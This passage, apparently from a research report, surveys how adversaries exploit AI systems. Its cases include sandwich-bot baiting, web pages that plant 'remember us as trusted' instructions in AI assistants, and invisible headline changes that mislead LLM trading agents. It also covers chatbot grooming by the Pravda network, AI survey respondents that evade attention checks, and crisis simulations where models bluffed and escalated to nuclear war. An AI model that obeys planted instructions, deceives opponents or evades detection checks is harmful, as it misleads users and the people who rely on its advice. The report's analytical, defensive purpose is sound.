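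Some traders run bots that look for a large purchase in this queue. The bot buys the same cryptocurrency just before the purchase goes through and sells it just afterwards, when the purchase has pushed up the price. This is called a sandwich trade, and it makes the original buyer pay more. The basic strategy is a written rule, and public accounts of the case don't suggest that the bots learned it from data.

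UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) describes how the brothers used this rule against the bots. They placed eight purchases in the queue as bait, and the bots prepared to trade around them. The bots' orders were supposed to stay private until the network had processed them. But the brothers ran a validator, a computer that takes turns with others to propose the next block, and a flaw in widely used software let them see those orders early.

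The brothers kept the bots' purchases in the block but replaced their own bait with sales of the same cryptocurrencies, so the bots ended up with assets that nobody else was about to buy. The operation took about 12 seconds, and the network fined the brothers' validator about one ether, Ethereum's own currency, then worth less than $2,000.

These aggressive bots were themselves tricked, like some of the deceptive models in the vending tests. They followed a predictable rule and depended on software that did not keep their orders private.

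In the criminal case, *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*, prosecutors called the scheme a "high-speed bait-and-switch", while the defence called it a legitimate strategy in a very competitive market (Raymond, *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*). The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 she acquitted both brothers.

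Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains Judge Jessica Clarke's reasoning. Wire fraud requires a false statement about something important, and she found that the brothers had not made one. When they placed a purchase in the queue, they were not promising the bots that it would appear in a particular block. She contrasted this with spoofing, which takes place on regulated exchanges whose rules forbid traders to place orders they intend to cancel. No comparable rules bound the brothers on Ethereum.

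Protos' *Code is Law* notes that the judge did not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken some other law. Still, the ruling matters for the view that protection should come from rules around the model. Sarao and the Peraire-Buenos both displayed orders meant to mislead other traders' software, but only Sarao had broken an explicit market rule. A company that relies on the courts to deter people from fooling its AI agent may get little help unless the marketplace has clear terms of use.

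### Web pages written for chatbots

In 2025 and 2026, the same kind of contest reached consumer products. People ask chatbots what to buy, and the chatbots often base their answers on web pages that sellers control. Marketers call getting a product into those answers generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. These chatbots learned from data, so the evidence applies directly to modern AI.

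Much of this work is harmless, such as adding accurate measurements and a clear returns policy so that a chatbot can compare products more easily. But in the laboratory shops described earlier, some small changes in wording also increased sales to AI shoppers without any change to the product.

Some companies have planted instructions for AI assistants in web pages. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described pages with buttons that offered to summarise the page using AI. Clicking the button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request already written. Besides asking for a summary, the request told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, which could influence its advice in later conversations. The researchers found dozens of such requests from about 30 ordinary businesses. This count doesn't show how many assistants followed the instruction or how many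 customers bought something worse as a result.

A seller can run an adaptive test at very little cost by asking a popular chatbot to recommend a product, changing its own product page, asking again later and keeping the changes that improve its position. Wang and colleagues' search for profitable bargaining opponents worked in much the same way, with profit as the feedback. The seller's feedback is slower and less reliable, because chatbots' answers vary and developers update the models, but a change that works may influence thousands of shoppers at once.

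Like the people represented by weaker agents in Project Deal, customers are unlikely to notice a slightly worse purchase. A company that buys homes, as Zillow did, eventually discovers its losses when it resells them, but shoppers and chatbot developers get no similar feedback.

### Trading agents that read headlines

Language models can now read news for trading systems, as cruder programs did in 2013. In the 2026 study *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov tested how easily someone could mislead these models. Their simulated trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether the news about a company was good or bad. The attacker couldn't tamper with the system but could alter headlines on a single day.

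The researchers made changes that a human reader would not see. Some changes replaced letters in a company's name with near-identical characters, so the model failed to connect the news with the right stock. Others hid extra words in the headline to change its apparent tone. In the worst case, one day of altered headlines reduced the system's annual return by nearly 18 percentage points over a test of about 14 months.

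The 2013 post fooled people as well as programs, so people quickly noticed and corrected it. An invisible change might go unnoticed for much longer. But software can check text for hidden words and unusual characters before a model reads it. That filter wouldn't have stopped a plain false statement from a trusted account. The study replayed past prices, so other traders couldn't react to the system's mistakes. Its results therefore give an idea of what a system could lose, but they don't show how much an attacker could earn in a real market.

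### Missing successes and disputed causes

Regulators and courts mostly see attacks that worked, so case records can't show how often such attacks fail. A trading firm whose program ignored Sarao's orders had nothing to report, and neither did a home buyer that turned down overpriced houses. Sarao's case doesn't give a success rate either, because its 12 days were examples of days on which the CFTC said his orders had moved the price, not a count of every time the method worked.

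Slow detection makes the records even less complete. The CFTC filed its complaint against Sarao almost five years after the crash, and he kept spoofing for most of that time. Traders who stopped sooner or made less money may never have attracted attention.

The causes of these events are hard to establish because nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without Sarao's orders, or sell Zillow's houses in a market that kept booming. Aldrich and colleagues note that many causes may have interacted during the crash, which makes it easy to mistake coincidence for cause. People who explain such events often have a stake in the explanation too. Zillow's executives had reason to blame an unpredictable market rather than their own offers, while Opendoor's co-founder had reason to blame Zillow's offers.

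## Diplomacy games and simulated international crises

Political negotiations are just as hard to rerun, so researchers who study how AI systems cope with political opponents often use games and simulations. They often choose Diplomacy, a board game from the 1950s in which seven players each run a European power just before the First World War.

The Diplomacy board has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Before each turn, the players talk in private and can promise one another anything. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit that attacks a defender of equal strength fails unless another unit, which may belong to a different player, supports it.

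Suppose England promises to support a German attack on Sweden, and Germany sends its fleet there. If England has ordered an attack on Germany instead, Germany finds out too late to change its own orders. The rules don't punish England for lying, although the other players may trust it less afterwards.

The powers in Diplomacy start roughly equal, so a player who trusts nobody gets no support and rarely wins. But only one player can win, so someone who trusts every ally is likely to lose supply centres to one of them eventually. An equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing, because several players can combine against one. Political parties that need coalition partners face a similar problem, although they also have to deal with the same partners again after the next election.

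### Self-play among people

Programs first learned no-press Diplomacy, a version in which players cannot talk and communicate only through their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's work on this version. An earlier program, DORA, had learned entirely by self-play. It was better than people at a two-player form of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

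The reason is that players can cooperate in many ways, and people use only a few of them. A program that learned to talk only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. In the silent game, DORA learned habits that suited its copies but that human players did not share. Starting the training from an imitation of human players helped only a little, because the program drifted away from human habits as self-play continued.

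Bakhtin and colleagues therefore penalised the program for departing from human play throughout its training. It maximises

u(π) − λD(π, τ),

where π is its strategy, u(π) is its expected score, and τ is a prediction of what a person would do, learned from records of human games. D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For example, suppose that attacking a neighbour has an expected score of 0.30 and supporting it 0.25, and that people in this position attack 10 per cent of the time. The best strategy attacks about 15 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94 per cent of the time when λ is 0.01. The finished program, Diplodocus, assumes that other players vary in how closely they follow human habits, and uses a low λ for its own moves.

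Meta tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each program played 50 games, always against six people. The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so an even share is about 14 per cent.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% | 1 |
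| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play kept less close to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

Training by self-play alone hurt DORA's performance, but it still did about as well as an average player. The gap by which it trailed Diplodocus is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could easily be.

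The tournament also protected the programs from some political tactics. People knew that one player was a program but not which one, and Meta paid them by the hour so that they had less reason to collude. Without these measures, the six people might have agreed to eliminate the program first.

### Cicero and the value of talk

Later in 2022, Meta published Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, explain that Cicero infers other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations, plans its moves and passes them to a language model, which writes messages to further the plan. Filters block drafts that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to a rival. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human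 average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once.

That result doesn't show whether Cicero won through its negotiation or its choice of moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to assess these skills separately in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew from the start that they were playing against a program.

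Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The comparison by country is clearer evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres when it played Austria, while people averaged 1.0, though the two did about equally well as Italy.

Cicero's messages seem to have helped it little. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, only three of the seven players could send messages. The best form of communication gained them about 0.2 supply centres, which was indistinguishable from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. However, these games can't show how much Cicero's messages influenced people.

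To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned moves before the talks and checked whether the player then adopted a move that someone else had suggested. People succeeded in 21 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 11 per cent.

People also lied to Cicero more than to one another. They marked about 5 per cent of their messages to it (273) as deliberate lies, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to other people (45). The study didn't measure whether Cicero detected these lies, but people persuaded it in only 9 per cent of their attempts. Cicero may therefore have withstood lies mainly because messages of any kind had little effect on its moves. This defence would work less well in a game where a player can't win without close allies.

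People were poor at detecting lies. They caught five of the 45 lies other people told them, while random accusations at the same rate would have caught about three. They suspected 14 per cent of Cicero's messages and 7 per cent of those from people, even though an automatic check found that Cicero broke its promises less often. The check was right only about half the time when it reported a broken promise, so the difference in honesty is uncertain. People's greater suspicion of Cicero is well established, and it could make it harder for any negotiator known to be a machine to find allies.

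Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, but the players' overall score is weak evidence for this. By the end of a game, players' guesses scored 0.81 out of a perfect 1. Because most opponents were Cicero, a player who guessed that every opponent was Cicero would have scored about 0.8 on the usual definition of this score. Players who had faced Cicero before did better than newcomers, which is some evidence that people learn its habits.

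### General language models at the board

Cicero was built specifically for Diplomacy, but more recent studies have general language models play the game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) ran Diplomacy games with models such as GPT-4o and o1, with and without a negotiation phase. Comparing the two conditions can show whether negotiation helps a particular model, which Cicero's league results could not show.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, for about $1 a game with a fairly small model. The study evaluated 16 models and had a selection of them play France in 20 games against the same opponents. Using the same opponents makes the comparison fair but the test static. France is the easiest power to play, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues. The scoring also rewards caution, because surviving one more year counts as much as holding one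 more supply centre.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the negotiation tactics in people's and models' messages, such as reassuring an ally about its position, and then relates these tactics to success in the game. A link between a tactic and success wouldn't prove that the tactic works, since a player who is already winning may have more reason to reassure others.

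### A tournament of nuclear crises

Other researchers have models play governments in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that several models of the time tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the scenario was worded.

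Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer crises with newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states resemble the Cold War superpowers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

On every turn, each model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software assigned each move a number, but the models saw only descriptions. For example, a full-scale conventional assault counted as 80, a first nuclear strike on a military target as 450, and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

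The two sides moved simultaneously, and the side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game. Moves involving nuclear weapons or threats had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. The table excludes games between copies of the same model.

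| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

### Reading a rival's restraint

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually either announced restraint and showed it, or did less than it had threatened. In its private reasoning, Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer whose repeated retreats undermined its threats, and Claude kept escalating. GPT-5.2's reasoning acknowledged that its rival might read restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 didn't change course. The negotiating agents studied by Cosentino and colleagues similarly struggled to turn knowledge of the other side into better terms.

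Claude's notes are good evidence that it recognised an opponent's habit, but weaker evidence that it won by exploiting it. In games without a deadline, Claude's average move was 187 on the hidden scale, while GPT-5.2's was 78. Since the higher move gained territory, a model that escalated this much would probably have beaten GPT-5.2 without learning anything about it. Claude's average was hardly different in games with a deadline, at 198.

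To test for learning, a researcher could put Claude in the same position with its rival's record hidden, or replaced by a bolder one, and see whether Claude's moves changed. The tournament did not include this comparison, but Payne cites related evidence from his earlier work with Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In those games, Google's Gemini model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this sharply reduced their payoffs.

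Claude's moves also followed a pattern that its rivals could have exploited. When its moves were low on the scale, they matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, 70 per cent of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced. The rivals could see its recent signals and moves side by side but did not adjust. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap between Claude's signals and moves to poor self-control rather than a deliberate strategy.

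GPT-5.2's record of restraint became misleading when the game had a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear test at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won the game with that move. On two other turns, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats, and the turn ended in all-out nuclear war. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move, which a random accident then escalated to the maximum.

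Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, although he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. But it probably became aggressive simply because the deadline changed its incentives, and its earlier restraint happened to make the change surprising. Before one attack, it wrote that it was losing on territory and had almost no time left. It also signalled the same move it chose, so it wasn't hiding the attack behind a peaceful message.

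Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have misjudged it, as its rivals did. Payne suspects that preference training restrained the model up to a high threshold, but acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. Claude and Gemini also had preference training, yet were much more aggressive.

### Invented states and loaded wording

Twenty-one games is a small sample for drawing conclusions about three models, seven scenarios and two kinds of deadline. If a deadline made no difference to GPT-5.2's chance of winning, a split at least as uneven as 0 wins in 4 games and 6 wins in 8 would still occur about 6 per cent of the time.

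The games with and without deadlines also had different stories. Those without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. In one scenario with a deadline, the instructions said that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", and in another they said that a government facing national annihilation must consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A fairer comparison would use the same text with and without the deadline.

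The descriptions of the leaders may also have affected how the models played. Gemini's output described its unpredictability as a tool, which Payne compares to Richard Nixon's "madman theory", but the instructions had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style. The descriptions therefore probably don't explain the differences between the models, but they may still have made all three more reckless.

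No model chose any of the eight moves that conceded something to the other side. This is weak evidence of how the models would advise a real government, because under the rules a side lost territory whenever it chose the milder move. A real government can get something in return for a concession, such as a prisoner exchange or the lifting of sanctions.

Bluffing in Payne's simulation also worked differently than in Diplomacy or a real crisis. Payne describes the signals inconsistently, but according to his detailed description of a turn, a rival saw a signal only on the next turn, together with the move it had accompanied. If so, a false signal could mislead rivals only about later moves. Models also never told their rivals that an escalation had been an accident, although their instructions prompted them to consider doing so. Real governments can telephone each other and check a claim with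 spies, satellites or allies.

The instructions mention allies and the press, but neither could act in the simulation. There was also no parliament to refuse funding for the war, no general to question orders, and no voters to punish a leader for starting the war or backing down. In a real government, these groups can make a leader's threat more believable or stop the leader from carrying it out, so a habit that wins territory in the simulation might be useless or dangerous there.

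Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to help with tasks such as choosing targets and assessing escalation. An adversary would then see only what the government did after officials had accepted or rejected the model's advice, so the model's tendencies would be harder to learn. This protection would be weaker if the government used a commercial model that the adversary could practise against.

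## Bots, propaganda and fake respondents in real politics

Political operators can watch how public-facing systems respond to their tactics and adjust. They can see whether a social network suspends a fake account, whether a chatbot repeats a false story, and whether a survey company pays a fake respondent. An adversary who wants to mislead a government's AI adviser gets much less feedback, and may never see the advice.

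### Three generations of social bots

A social bot is an automated account that imitates a person. Operators use bots to make a candidate look popular or to spread a message. Researchers build classifiers to tell bots from people, but operators can see which accounts the platform suspends and build the next ones differently. The usual measure of the operators' success is the share of bots that escape detection.

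*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three generations of bots. Until around 2011, most bots had few followers and hardly any personal details, so they were easy to recognise. The next generation had detailed profiles, followed one another and no longer repeated the same message. Researchers built a classifier that worked well on these bots at first, but it could not find the third generation, which appeared from about 2016. Those bots used stolen names and photographs, attracted real followers and hid a few malicious messages among many harmless ones.

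Platforms removed 60 per cent of the older bots but only 5 per cent of the newer ones. This may simply be because the older accounts had been online for longer, but the newer bots were also much harder for people to recognise. In an experiment, hundreds of experienced social media users spotted 91 per cent of the older bots and 24 per cent of the newer ones.

Researchers responded by looking at groups of accounts, because one operator usually runs many bots and these tend to act alike. One detector encodes each account's actions as a string of letters, such as P for a post and S for a share, and looks for long sequences that many accounts have in common. This can expose bots that look convincing individually. However, it can miss a small group of loosely coordinated bots or mistake well-organised human supporters for bots.

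According to Cresci, detectors of both kinds arrive late. Researchers have to notice a new type of bot, collect examples and build a detector, and the bot's operator is free to act in the meantime.

### High scores and doubtful labels

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, measured how well a classifier detects types of bot that are missing from its training data. They collected more than 20 types of Twitter bot and trained a classifier that was over 97 per cent accurate on the types included in training. Then they left out one type at a time, retrained the classifier and tested it on the missing type. For some types, it found fewer than 1 per cent of the bots.

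Botometer, a public tool, also gave very uneven results in their tests. It rated 99 per cent of the bots that had promoted an Italian politician as probable bots, but under 3 per cent of a group of bots that posted a few links and then went silent. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) reports that a later version gives a random bot a higher bot score than a random person 97 per cent of the time. However, the accounts in that test were similar to the training data, and the paper also reports lower accuracy on new datasets.

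Testing a classifier on a type of bot left out of its training data is still a static test, because nobody designed those bots to beat that classifier. An operator who could test accounts against it and keep those it missed would probably evade detection more often. However, Echeverría and colleagues found that adding a small sample of a new botnet to the training data was sometimes enough to identify the rest, so an operator may have to keep inventing new types.

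The high scores may not mean much even for familiar bots. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined a popular dataset that Cresci and colleagues published in 2017. They found that a single yes/no question about each account separated its bots from its people with 98 per cent accuracy. One such question worked because the human accounts came from a study of tweets about natural disasters. A classifier could score almost perfectly on this dataset by learning how researchers collected it.

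The labels may also be wrong. In most datasets, people decided by eye which accounts were bots, and the experiment with experienced users suggests that people are bad at this. Hays and colleagues cite critics who found real people labelled as bots, and evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such labels could learn the same bias. These findings concern public tools, because platforms keep their own detectors and data secret.

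### Accounts run by language models

Bots that use language models no longer need to copy one another's messages. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of "swarms" of such accounts. The accounts would keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and work across several platforms. They would be much harder to catch with detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts.

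The adversary is whoever runs the swarm of accounts, and they can use engagement as feedback. They could post many versions of a message, see which ones people share, and have the other accounts build on those. They could easily count likes and replies, but would find it much harder to tell whether anyone had changed their vote.

Schroeder and colleagues distinguish the swarms they fear from the documented cases, which are fairly modest and don't meet their definition of a swarm. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on human staff, ran a Twitter operation in 2016, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In 2024, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) appeared in campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

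Its warnings go much further, to thousands of invented people who might create a false impression of broad public agreement, drive journalists and politicians out of public life with tailored abuse, or gradually undermine trust in an electoral commission. The paper calls these possibilities conditional and says the outcome depends partly on how platforms reward attention. It contains no experiment that estimates how likely they are.

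There is stronger evidence on how persuasive one of these accounts could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies in text conversations with British participants. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than these debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement.

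The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An account posing as a person would need similar limits to avoid suspicion. It might then persuade about as well as a coached debater, which would still be powerful for an operator who can run thousands of accounts.

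The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. Participants had also agreed to conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a stranger on a social network may ignore the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Neither their study nor the swarm paper measured the effect of AI accounts on an election.

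### The Pravda network

A propagandist can try to sway voters by influencing the chatbots they consult. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the articles. The technology news site The Decoder reports that one of the websites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

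These features led researchers to suspect that the network was aimed at AI systems, a tactic they named LLM (large language model) grooming. Nobody has published the operators' plans, and the researchers describe this only as a potential intent in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

A planted story can reach a chatbot's answers through the text developers use to train the next model or through the chatbot's web searches. Propagandists can find out within minutes whether the chatbot's searches pick up the story by asking about it, but they have to wait for the next model to see whether it learned the story from training. Researchers usually measure a campaign's success by the share of answers that present a false claim as true.

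NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found a rate of 33 per cent in an audit published in March 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a far lower rate in their own test that April.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all among NewsGuard's 10 |
| Material | 15 false stories from the network | 13 prompts, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard |
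| Answers repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers citing a Pravda site | Not compared here | 8% (34 of 416) |

The choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap. The five prompts from NewsGuard produced 160 of the 416 answers in the later study. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, only 13 per cent of the answers to them would have been false.

The choice of chatbots probably matters too. Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 false answers. But if the four chatbots tested in both studies also had a rate of 5 per cent in NewsGuard's audit, the other six must have averaged about 52 per cent for the overall average to be 33 per cent.

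The two groups also seem to have counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and that it used obscure prompts designed to get past chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders can't check its count. The later study is more transparent, but it covers only 13 prompts on a single day.

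Alyukov and colleagues attribute the false answers to a lack of reliable coverage, which researchers call a data void. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. No answers to questions about widely debunked stories cited a Pravda site. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to a much broader range of questions.

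This is good evidence that the network had not corrupted chatbots' answers in general. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a propagandist who invents a story also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered. The paper acknowledges that someone can create such a data void on purpose. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe websites until AI systems that summarise the web repeat it. An adaptive propagandist might therefore avoid famous stories and invent obscure ones, which a test of famous stories would miss.

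More reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help whether the gap in coverage was accidental or deliberate. But it would arrive late for a story invented the day before an election. Until then, a chatbot would do less harm if it admitted that it had found no trustworthy source.

In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts (UTS, 2025). One asked whether President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both stories as false. Two prompts are too few to show much. The figures of 33 and 5 per cent from the larger studies aren't reliable estimates for current chatbots either, because developers have replaced the ones tested.

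### AI respondents in opinion polls

Online surveys include checks to catch careless or fake respondents, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were designed to catch inattentive people, not adversaries who adapt. An adversary might want to collect the fee for taking part or change the survey's result, and in either case can learn from which responses the survey company accepts.

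Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent based on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the program received an invented age, education, income and home state, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The instructions were about 500 words long and did not specify how to answer particular questions. Westwood refined them on two kinds of question and kept them fixed for all the main tests.

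Westwood ran 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and the program made 10 mistakes in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It also declined 97.7 per cent of the tasks that are easy for a language model but too hard for most people. Its imitation of people had flaws, such as giving the right capital for about 75 per cent of American states, a rate Westwood considers unrealistically high.

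When Westwood gave the program a short instruction to favour the Republicans, the share of its invented voters who preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38 to 97 per cent. The share who called themselves Republicans hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only whether the sample had the right mix of parties would not have noticed the manipulation.

He then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. For example, a lead of one percentage point among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra responses for the other candidate reverse it. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses.

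These figures show how fragile a close poll is, but not that anyone has exploited this. Westwood calculated the effect of hypothetical fake responses. A real attacker would have to open accounts with the survey company and get them selected for the poll. Westwood acknowledges this and thinks polls that recruit people through random telephone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

### What survey researchers replied

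Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that it is harder for an AI respondent to get into a survey company's pool of respondents than to pass a questionnaire. Companies such as Prolific keep long records of each respondent's behaviour and devices, and they look for unusual patterns across surveys. Passing one questionnaire does not show that an AI respondent can build and maintain a believable history. They also accuse Westwood of treating three activities as one: people getting a chatbot's help with an answer, people handing a whole survey to an AI agent, and agents operating inside a survey company's system without human help.

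Westwood's critics also complain that he did not release his code, which makes his results hard to check. The complaint is fair, but releasing the code would have given a working tool to anyone who wanted to fake surveys. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the critics' reply. One of the critics works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey with 12 AI-detection tests to 211 people in person, several AI agents and respondents from seven online platforms. Many of the tests were useless because AI agents passed them or people failed them. Five worked well. Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of them, while every commercial AI agent given simple instructions failed at least one.

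| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |

People at home may fail because they paste text or look up answers, so the rates are not counts of AI agents. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person, which fits the claim that some companies screen respondents well. Because the rates varied across platforms, whether an online poll can be trusted depends partly on the platform.

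Six experts then built agents to get through the study's survey without having seen it, and the tests caught all six. Another expert knew every test and could practise on the survey. The tests never caught that agent, although the expert did not try to get past one of the five tests, a standard web check called reCAPTCHA. As in the Go experiments, testing against an adaptive attacker reversed the result of an easier test.

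Zhang and colleagues find the cost reassuring. The successful agent spent $6.23 on each survey to earn a $1 fee and took almost three times as long as a person, so nobody would use it for the fee. But a political attacker doesn't need to make a profit. At the same cost per response, the 97 fake responses at the top of Westwood's range would cost about $600, plus the cost of building the agent and obtaining accounts. Keeping the tests secret probably protects surveys better than cost does, and Zhang and colleagues advise survey designers to keep changing their tests.

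Fake responses had already changed one result in the researchers' data. Respondents on the MTurk platform were much more tolerant of using AI to answer surveys than people tested in person, but most of the difference disappeared once they removed everyone who had failed a test. This is close to a worst case for this kind of distortion, because users of AI agents are likely to approve of using them. Their views on taxes or immigration might differ less from everyone else's.

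Open survey links are easier to abuse. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey about foot care that received 32 responses in three weeks and had 2,334 a week later. The researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. They noticed because the total was implausibly high, which would not happen if someone added only 20 fake responses to a political poll.

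### Disputed truth and wrongful removal

Testers have to decide what counts as an error, and two honest testers could score the same chatbot differently. In about a third of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, chatbots presented the matter as one of "conflicting reports". That is a failure if the story is invented, but it may be the best available answer about a battle that ended an hour ago.

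Schroeder and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having platforms look for fake identities and hidden coordination, regardless of what the accounts say. A platform would then not have to rule on who is right about immigration, but it would still have to distinguish a swarm from a real protest movement, whose members may also post similar messages at the same time. The researchers concede that attackers could train swarms to imitate such movements.

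The operator of a system may also have an interest in the result. When Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company said that bots made up less than 5 per cent of the users it could earn money from, and Musk said that the share was much higher. Both had money at stake, and outsiders could not see the data needed to settle the question. Fake accounts can also inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. Governments are not neutral either. Politicians are among the main sources of misleading claims in their own countries, and a government could use a law against fake accounts to punish a hostile platform.

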